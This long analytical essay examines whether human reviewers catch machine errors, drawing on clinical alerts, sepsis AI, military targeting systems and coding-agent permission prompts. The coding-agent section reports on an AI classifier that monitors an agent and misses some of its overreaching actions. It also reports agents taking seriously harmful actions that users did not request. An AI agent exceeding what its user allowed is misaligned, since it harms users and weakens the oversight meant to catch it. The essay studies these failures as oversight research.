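On the figures in the table, the system would have to overlook more than about 59 per cent of unsafe drugs before students missed more errors with it than without it. This assumes that students would behave the same way however often it failed, and it ignores the safe drugs they left out because of false alarms. Real systems appear to be useful overall. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that they reduce medication errors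 and weaker evidence that they reduce injuries. It also lists overdependence on alerts among their unintended effects.

The students' readiness to obey false alarms looks like the opposite of what doctors do in hospitals. This is most likely because the students had been told to expect accurate alerts and had no long experience of bad ones. They were also less experienced than most hospital doctors and were not treating real patients. High override rates in hospitals are evidence against the claim that doctors obey every warning they see, but they are very weak evidence about whether doctors would notice an error that the software missed.

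### Routine prescribing and urgent care

Few prescribing alerts set a deadline, but most doctors spend very little time on them. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* reports that doctors and other prescribers at Duke closed 67 per cent of inpatient alerts and 39 per cent of clinic alerts within three seconds. The study excluded drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because the software could not time them, and many of the alerts it covered were about paperwork. Staff spent longer on alerts about patient safety, but still only about five seconds.

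Prescribers spent little time on alerts. The median prescriber saw 12 a month and spent less than a minute on them, while the busiest 5 per cent averaged 169 alerts and 13 minutes. Reading every alert properly would not have taken much of a working day. The pressure comes from whatever else the doctor is doing when an alert appears, and from the expectation that the alert will be irrelevant.

Routine prescribing seems to produce lower override rates than urgent care. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger, Nanji and colleagues, 2013) studied interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many of the unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 alerts, compared with 8 per cent of interaction alerts in the Boston intensive care units. Reviewers judged 68 per cent of a sample of the primary-care overrides appropriate, even though the sample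 came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers at work on three English cardiology wards for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, and found that staff overrode 69 per cent of 199 alerts.

Poly and colleagues cite a study of one Korean hospital's alerts about drugs that should not be given together. Doctors overrode 94 per cent of these alerts in the emergency department and 57 per cent on general wards.

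Time pressure may explain part of that gap, but emergency patients also differ from ward patients. A drug that is too risky for a stable patient may be the best choice for someone who could die within the hour, and a single dose under close observation is less dangerous than a month's supply. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to compare similar patients and similar alerts. They have little data for this, since fewer than a tenth of override studies come from emergency departments, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*.

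### AI alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Newer systems warn that a patient may be about to deteriorate or may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These alerts are more urgent than most prescribing alerts, and the response is less definite because someone is meant to go and assess the patient rather than decide whether to cancel one drug order.

*DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) examines responses to DeepCARS, an AI system that scores ward patients' risk of cardiac arrest, at a Korean university hospital. When a patient's score is high enough, the system texts the doctor in charge and the nurses' station. The study took place during a national dispute in which trainee doctors resigned in large numbers, and the hospital had cut its beds from 1,178 to 880.

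Of 830 patients with high scores, 489 received what the researchers called active intervention: a specialist consultation, a transfer to intensive care, or a formal decision not to use life-sustaining treatment. Doctors only observed the other 341, or 41 per cent. This is not an override rate, because it would include both doctors who responded to the alert properly by examining the patient, finding nothing alarming and continuing to watch, and doctors who never read the text message.

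Jang and colleagues conclude that doctors were good at recognising which patients were in real danger, because patients who received an intervention died much more often than those who were only observed. The article's abstract reports that 34.8 per cent of the intervention group and 9.7 per cent of the observation group died, but its results section gives 38.2 and 1.8 per cent. Depending on which figures are correct, about 33 or about 6 patients died after doctors had chosen only to observe them.

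The comparison is also partly circular. The intervention group included patients for whom doctors had decided against life-sustaining treatment, and 65.5 per cent of these patients died. Doctors may have correctly identified that they were dying, but the decision also ruled out resuscitation and ventilation. The low death rate among observed patients is better evidence of good judgement, if the 1.8 per cent figure is correct.

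Doctors in Qatar also acted on only a minority of alerts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026) covers about 1,900 children, of whom 659 had a sepsis alert at admission. Staff managed 107 children as having sepsis because there was an alert and they also suspected sepsis themselves. Physicians confirmed sepsis in 114 children altogether, so at least 545 of the 659 alerts at admission were for children without confirmed sepsis, and treating all of those children for it would have been a mistake.

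The Qatari staff also suspected sepsis in 35 children who had no alert, and treated another 18 for sepsis although the records showed neither an alert nor a suspicion. Laboratory cultures were positive in 3 of the 35 and 4 of the 18. These numbers are small, but they are direct evidence that staff acted without an alert, which prescribing logs can't provide.

Neither study shows how quickly people responded. Jang and colleagues recorded what doctors did after an alert but not how long they took. The Qatari researchers reviewed actions over the following 24 hours, which is a long time for a child with sepsis. The time an alert stays open on a screen, which was measured at Duke, doesn't show response speed either, because a doctor can close the alert at once and then hurry to the patient.

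The accuracy of these systems is hardest to establish for the cases that develop fastest. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested a commercial model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores for them were unreliable. This was a fair test of the model as its developer recommends using it, but doctors still have to treat those patients without a dependable score to accept or reject.

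A normal deterioration score is often weak reassurance. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) reports that the warning scores in common use often detect fewer than 25 per cent of events, partly because staff record vital signs late or inconsistently. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate, and a score flags 5 of them along with 50 patients who are not. Of the 945 patients it doesn't flag, 15 will deteriorate, so the risk for a patient with a normal score is 1.6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for all patients. Clinicians often notice subtle signs before the recorded data change, so a nurse who is worried about a patient with a normal score has good reason to call a doctor.

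## Approving AI-proposed targets and AI agents' actions in large numbers

Some people give only nominal approval to an AI system's proposals: they must authorise each one before the system can act, but they lack the time or the information to judge it. A doctor who doubts a warning, by contrast, can usually open the patient's chart.

Nominal approval can leave the same record as automation bias, but an unbiased reviewer would also miss the errors. Suppose an officer sees only a name and an "approve" button, and knows that one proposed target in ten is wrong. Nothing on the screen shows which names are wrong, so each has a 10 per cent chance of being an error, however sceptical the officer is. By the rule for justified reliance, the officer should reject every name if striking the wrong person does more than nine times as much harm as sparing a real target, and approve every name if it does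 less. Neither policy picks out the errors. Whoever decided to act on such a list has in effect already made the decision, and the officer's approval adds nothing to it.

An experimenter could tell the two problems apart by giving the same reviewers the missing evidence and enough time to use it. If they then caught the errors, their earlier approval had been nominal. If they still approved proposals that the evidence plainly contradicted, they were giving the machine too much weight. As far as the public record shows, nobody has run this experiment on real targeting staff. A hurried reviewer may well have both problems.

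### Lavender and the twenty-second check

*‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, described an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Unnamed sources said that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians for possible air strikes. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

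Checking that a target is male catches an error only if the system has marked a woman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites an error rate of 10 per cent from the same investigation. Its examples are a man with the same name as a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number. A man marked for either reason would pass the check. The officer would have needed different information to catch the mistake, so another 20 seconds with the same screen might not have helped.

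The shortage of time was also partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, which is about a month's work for one officer. At ten minutes each, they take about 770 shifts, which 26 officers could work in a month. An army at war could probably have spared more than one officer's time for a list that long, though it may have lacked trained analysts, and even ten minutes might not have been enough to check the intelligence on a suspect.

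The Israeli military disputes this and says that Lavender's output is only advisory. The Conversation quotes its statement that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The same article cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". These accounts can all be true, because the military was describing its rules and the sources were describing what people did. But the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person describing their own habit, so we can't treat it as an average for the army.

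No rejection rate for Lavender appears to be public, and a rate alone would not settle the dispute. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. If a fifth of them were women, officers who checked only the target's sex would have rejected 740 people, an override rate of 2 per cent, and approved the other 2,960 people marked in error.

### A thousand targets in a day

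The United States used AI in targeting on a larger scale when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and suggests weapons for them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI".

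US officials insist that people remain in charge. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not say how long people had for each final decision. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says the time for review was "exceedingly small" but gives no figure.

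There are no official figures, but the number of strikes gives a rough idea of the time available to review each target. A single reviewer working through the first 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

| Targets struck in a day | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, ten teams in parallel |
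|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 500 | about 3 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 300 | about 5 minutes | 48 minutes |

These times cover only the targets that US forces struck. Reviewers who reject some proposals must review more to reach the same number of strikes. If they rejected one in five, 1,000 strikes would require 1,250 proposals, and the single reviewer would have 69 seconds for each. A commander who wants a fixed number of strikes a day therefore puts pressure on reviewers not to reject anything.

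The table is only a rough guide, mainly because much of the work on a target can happen long before the strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual steps. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Specialists then match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into a war plan and then into orders. A fixed site such as an air base may have had hours of review, spread over years, before the first day of the war. A mobile missile launcher that appeared that morning would have had no earlier review, and its reviewers may have had far less time than the average.

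Staff size also affects how much human attention each target gets. CSIS describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The staff was about a hundredth of the size, but the analysis given to each target may have fallen by much less. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that before such tools existed people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the cell in Iraq, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people who did only that. Twenty people who no longer had to gather data could then give each target about a third as much analysis as before.

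The Army's ambitions would leave less time for each decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one soldier's time. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". However, the comparison it cites is about how much work the 20 people could do, and CSIS gives no figures for how many wrong targets they caught.

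### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death counts range from 156 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. According to Defense One, a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency missed the change and the school became a target.

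Sources told Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) that outdated targeting data was the likely cause. Whether AI contributed is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably ordinary human error and was unlikely to have come from new technology. GZERO Media treats Minab as an example of people blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also calls AI's role unclear, but says that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Defense One argues that Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could check them.

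A later account describes a different failure. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

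If CNN's sources are right, officials in the Minab case overrode the software's correct recommendation to check again, so the failure was not simply one of trusting a machine too much. In the terms used for clinical alerts, they rejected a valid warning. They may have seen a great many warnings about old data and had little time to act on them. The same officials then approved a target that they should have rejected. Someone reading a log of overrides might take the first decision as evidence of human independence and the second as evidence of deference.

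The accounts also differ on what a final reviewer could have done. If the reviewer saw only the database, and it described the school as part of the base, the approval was nominal and 14 minutes would have been no better than 86 seconds. If there was a warning on the screen, or a note that called the building a school, a minute might have been enough. We can't tell which happened without the Pentagon's findings. According to KEYT, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, which ran the campaign, held on to it. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

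No veto rate for Maven appears to be public either. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed in Iran. The White House said that more than 13,000 targets were struck in the first 38 days, but that total excludes the proposals people rejected. It would be consistent with staff rejecting 7 per cent of 14,000 proposals or half of 26,000. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that even the number of Maven-assisted US strikes in the earlier wars in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

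Shabibi describes one of those strikes, which shows how hard it would be to score a veto as right or wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and took off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat was telling the truth, the person who judged who was inside it, in the middle of a raid, made the mistake.

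Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without such checks, nobody can calculate a catch rate, even with a complete record of vetoes.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

Software companies can count approvals more easily than armies can, and Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code, its AI agent that writes software on the user's computer. Under the original default, Claude Code had to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

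The approval rate does not establish that many users were clicking by reflex, as Anthropic thinks they were, because most of the commands were probably safe, as the company acknowledges. If 3 per cent of requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97 per cent. The fall in rejections from 7 to 3 per cent might mean that users had become less careful or that the agent had improved.

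The rate also leaves out every command that users had told the agent not to ask about, so it is an incomplete measure of human oversight. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two per cent had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

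Users had understandable reasons to avoid the prompts. Anthropic says that developers faced dozens or hundreds of them a day. A developer who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would lose an hour and forty minutes. If one command in a thousand was dangerous, a developer reading at that pace would spend more than eight hours for each dangerous command they caught. That could be worthwhile if the agent had access to a bank's live database, but not if it could only damage a spare copy of a hobby project. Approving without reading may therefore be a sensible bet, even for a developer who doesn't believe the agent is always right.

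### A dangerous command in every session

To find out how often people caught a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

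Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The company reports that these included 800 commands that a person had approved, and that the classifier allowed six that a person had rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
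|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have affected the human catch rate much, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 12 to 16 per cent.

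These approvals were not fully nominal, because the dangerous command was on the screen and a professional who read it should usually have recognised the danger. Most testers either did not read it or did not think it worth stopping. Some may have reasoned that a command could do no real harm in an artificial environment. They might have been more careful with their own work, so the catch rate in ordinary use could be higher than 13.6 per cent.

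About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The difference is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, which would have partly solved this problem.

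It also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just less willing to refuse anything. Suppose they rejected 3 per cent of safe commands early in a session, the rejection rate for all prompts in ordinary use. Their sensitivity, d′, would then be about 0.9. If they still rejected 3 per cent of safe commands after 50 prompts, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 0.2, which is close to guessing. But if they rejected only 0.5 per cent of safe commands by then, their sensitivity would be unchanged, and they would only have raised their threshold for saying no.

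The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work knows whether that includes deleting its history, but the classifier has to infer this. People who read the prompts carefully therefore have an advantage that the test with planted commands could not measure. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

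The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Also, if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if such harm was equally common across all sessions in both modes.

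Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its product. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The classifier now decides on most risky actions. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. The company had a commercial reason for the change, since it reports that business customers in auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Outside firms tested the classifier against attacks but did not test the people it replaced. The approval rates come from the company's own usage data, which outsiders cannot check.

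### Approving a plan or interrupting the agent

The same users who approved 97 per cent of individual actions rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they evidently do not approve everything. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone whether it describes the job they wanted done. A permission prompt may interrupt the user's thinking about the task with a line of code whose effects take effort to work out.

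The two figures do not measure the same thing, though. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent is weak evidence of how many dangerous plans people catch. It also doesn't show whether the agent then kept to the plans they approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Someone who relies on the plan in this way may review it carefully but never look at the work itself.

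Users can also supervise an agent through control by exception, letting it run while they watch and interrupting when something looks wrong. A user who seldom approves individual steps may still be supervising closely in this way, but in the prompt data would look like someone who had given up on oversight. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a count of interruptions, so it doesn't show how many such users there are.

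An interruption rate could also mislead. If an agent takes 400 actions in an hour-long session and the user stops it twice, the user has overridden 0.5 per cent of its actions, which looks much worse than the 3 per cent of prompts that users reject. But if every session goes like this one, the user intervenes in all of them, and each interruption may prevent dozens of further mistakes. To judge whether interrupting works better than approving, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in both kinds of session and count how many the users stopped before they took effect.

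Someone must also be present to interrupt an agent. Mitchell and colleagues note that watching an agent in real time can help people spot mistakes early. People can do this only while they keep up with the agent, which is harder on longer tasks. Anthropic reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leave agents running overnight in auto mode and review the finished code in the morning. The engineers can still reject the code, but the agent has already run every command it used to write it.

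## What helps operators reject the right recommendations

An organisation can retrain its reviewers, redesign their screens or change the rules they work under. Any of these may change how often reviewers override the machine, but it helps only if they reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting too many more of the correct ones.

When errors are rare, a small rise in false overrides can cancel the benefit of catching more errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a training course raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points. Reviewers then catch ten more errors. If the course also raises the false override rate by one percentage point, they reject about ten more correct recommendations, and the total number of mistakes stays about the same.

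### Training with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that a machine sometimes fails with letting them see it fail. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels and gas flows. All of them were told that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail in training, where it missed two of ten faults.

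In the test that followed, the aid handled eleven faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| | Only told about failures | Met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed fault but did not reduce commission errors, which an override would prevent. The analysis included only 23 students, so 80 per cent is about eight people, though a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

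In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, the aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training rather than missing faults. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn about the particular kind of failure they have experienced. Skitka's results fit this explanation less well, since a briefing about automation bias, without any practice failures, reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

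The students who had only heard about failures caught up as soon as they overlooked one. Training with failures may therefore do little more than let people overlook their first one where it causes no damage. That is still very useful if the first real failure would kill someone.

More checking does not always lead to the right decision. About four-fifths of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one of the readings that would have exposed it, but the rest had displayed them all and still followed it. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and list it among the reasons that automation bias is hard to eliminate. Checking also takes time. While the aid reported no fault, students whose aid had previously missed faults looked up about a third more information per minute than the others. A busier operator might have had to take the time for this from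 another task.

Bahner and colleagues did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the automation fail during training also makes people doubt correct advice. Training can also increase compliance. The programme that Pritchett and Fleming tested made airline pilots more likely to follow collision-avoidance commands.

Reviewers of this research are pessimistic. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in experts or in novices. Lyell and colleagues wrote in 2017 that remedies, including exposure to failures and prompts to verify, had had little success. Training might still reduce the bias without preventing it, though, and a course that halved commission errors without adding false overrides would be well worthwhile.

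### Patriot crews after 2003

The US Army had to retrain its Patriot crews after they shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to engage and added similar incidents to its training. Instructors began teaching operators how to query the system to check its classification of a track.

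Querying a track can help a crew tell a false track from a real one, but general scepticism would make the crew hesitate over real missiles too. Hawley also warns that operators who distrust the automation and intervene too much could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once.

The reforms did not go as far as Hawley wanted. The Army mostly added to older courses and did not substantially lengthen the training. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017 he still saw similar errors in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

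The spacecraft experiments suggest that an operator who has practised with the false tracks of 2003 may recognise another false track but miss a new kind of failure. Hawley recommends training crews on a wide range of "tough cases" and keeping them in the job long enough to build expertise. But he admits that simulators prepare crews poorly for extreme situations, where a person most needs to step in.

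Hawley had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, but his assessment is a judgement and contains no error counts. Testers also look for situations that cause trouble, so mistakes in tests do not prove that the reforms failed. Crews may have caught more false tracks in 2017 than in 2003 while still missing some.

### What people have to answer for

People may check a machine's output more carefully if they must answer for the result, but this depends largely on which decisions they have to defend. If a hospital asks doctors to justify only their overrides, a doctor can follow a wrong warning without explaining anything. It is then safer for the doctor to override less often, whether or not the warnings are right. The Allegheny hotline created the same incentive by requiring a supervisor's approval only for dismissing a mandatory flag. To encourage accuracy, an organisation would have to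 hold people responsible for following wrong recommendations as well as for overriding right ones.

Many prescribing systems make doctors give a reason before they override an alert. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on such systems and found no sign that asking for a reason made doctors accept more alerts. The reasons can also be unreliable. In research they cite, doctors often justified an override by promising to monitor the patient, but the records contained evidence of monitoring in only 36 per cent of those cases.

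Asking operators for a reason is a weak form of accountability because often nobody reads the answer. Mosier and colleagues tried a stronger way to make pilots feel accountable, but it had no significant effect either.

### Confidence, evidence and a first opinion

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, an article on software for planning cancer treatment, suggests showing users how uncertain the AI is. This can help if the AI tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the AI marks 150 as uncertain, 60 of them wrong. A reviewer with time to check 150 properly would come across about 15 errors by choosing at random and 60 by choosing the marked ones.

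The other 40 errors then become harder to catch, because their high confidence scores give the reviewer a reason not to look at them.

Designers can also show people the evidence behind a warning. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, includes a randomised trial of 2,140 drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Doctors accepted fewer alerts when these showed the patient's potassium level, which some drug combinations raise dangerously.

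Displaying a patient's potassium level with the alert gives the doctor a better reason to override the alert if the level is normal and to accept it if the level is high. If the display helps, acceptance should fall for patients with normal levels and rise for those with high levels. The overall acceptance rate could then go up or down, so it doesn't show by itself whether the display helped.

Some indirect evidence supports alerts that use test results. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts linking a drug to a laboratory result improved prescribing in nine of eleven studies, compared with five of ten for drug-interaction alerts. Most of these studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and the two kinds of alert warn of different dangers.

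Operators can also be required to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The machine's answer then can't influence how they read the evidence, and agreement between the two is a stronger sign that the judgement is right. Forming their own view first may be how the Allegheny staff noticed scores that were too low.

Making a judgement first does not fully protect people from bad advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. People may also keep their first answer when the machine's is better. The volunteers in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' bail experiment seldom changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. If recording an opinion first makes people stubborn, they will reject more good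 advice as well as more bad.

Once the correct answers are known, a manager can use the record this method produces to count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. But the method is too slow for some work. A clerk with 48 seconds for each case might have time for a quick first judgement, but a Patriot operator with fifteen seconds would probably not have time to compare two answers.

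### Removing and ranking alerts

Hospitals have tried the simpler remedy of no longer showing doctors warnings that are usually irrelevant. Doctors then see fewer wrong recommendations, so they make fewer errors even if they get no better at spotting the wrong ones.

*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* provides the best evidence, from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched in random order to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the average number of high-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses given. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18). Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often properly monitored those who received a high-risk combination.

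This trial measured what patients received, which is more informative than what doctors clicked. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four gained alerts and had none removed, so part of the benefit may come from having warnings at all. Some patients also need a high-risk combination, so a lower total of these combinations does not show that doctors withheld them from the right people.

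Acceptance rates can mislead about the same remedy. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a hospital that stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. Doctors accepted 2.1 per cent of 19,217 alerts before the change and 3.9 per cent of 4,461 afterwards. The rate nearly doubled, but the number of accepted alerts fell by about 230, from roughly 404 to 174. If most of those 230 were valid warnings, the change removed some protection along with the unhelpful alerts.

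Other hospitals keep all the alerts but rank them by severity. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison in which doctors accepted 100 per cent of the most severe alerts where the software ranked them, and 34 per cent where it did not. A rate of exactly 100 per cent is suspicious, because it would also result if the software did not let doctors refuse. Hospitals also often change several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of ranking. In one before-and-after study, doctors became four times as likely to accept an alert while prescribing, but the hospital had changed the ranking, the display, the tailoring to patients and the timing of checks.

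Hussain and colleagues found no clear benefit from ranking. The only design that seemed to help sent alerts to the person best placed to deal with them, usually a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor. Doctors accepted 39 per cent of advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 62 per cent of advice that reached them in other ways, mostly through pharmacists. A pharmacist can dismiss an irrelevant alert before it reaches the doctor. But doctors may also find it harder to refuse a colleague than a pop-up, in which case they would accept more of the pharmacist's mistakes. Only eight of the studies checked whether the alerts or the overrides were appropriate.

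Even the acceptance rates depend on how researchers count. Some count clicks on the alert, while others search the patient's chart for a later change, such as a lower dose. Three studies did both:

| Study, as reported by Hussain and colleagues | Accepted, counting clicks | Accepted, counting later changes |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |

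The higher figures include changes that doctors would have made without the alert. A hospital that changed its counting method along with its software could report a large improvement that had not happened. Study design also matters. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 8 of 13 randomised trials found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with 50 of 56 studies of other designs.

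### Hard stops

A hard stop blocks an order unless the doctor meets a further condition, such as getting a specialist's approval. It makes overriding more difficult but isn't designed to help doctors decide when they should override.

Researchers tested a near-hard stop alert at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. The alert was meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase its effect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to standard practice. The desired response was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians responded this way to 57.2 per cent of the near-hard stops, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group.

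The university's review board halted the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had received necessary treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* adds that some of the problems arose because doctors inadvertently stopped warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four patients was harmed.

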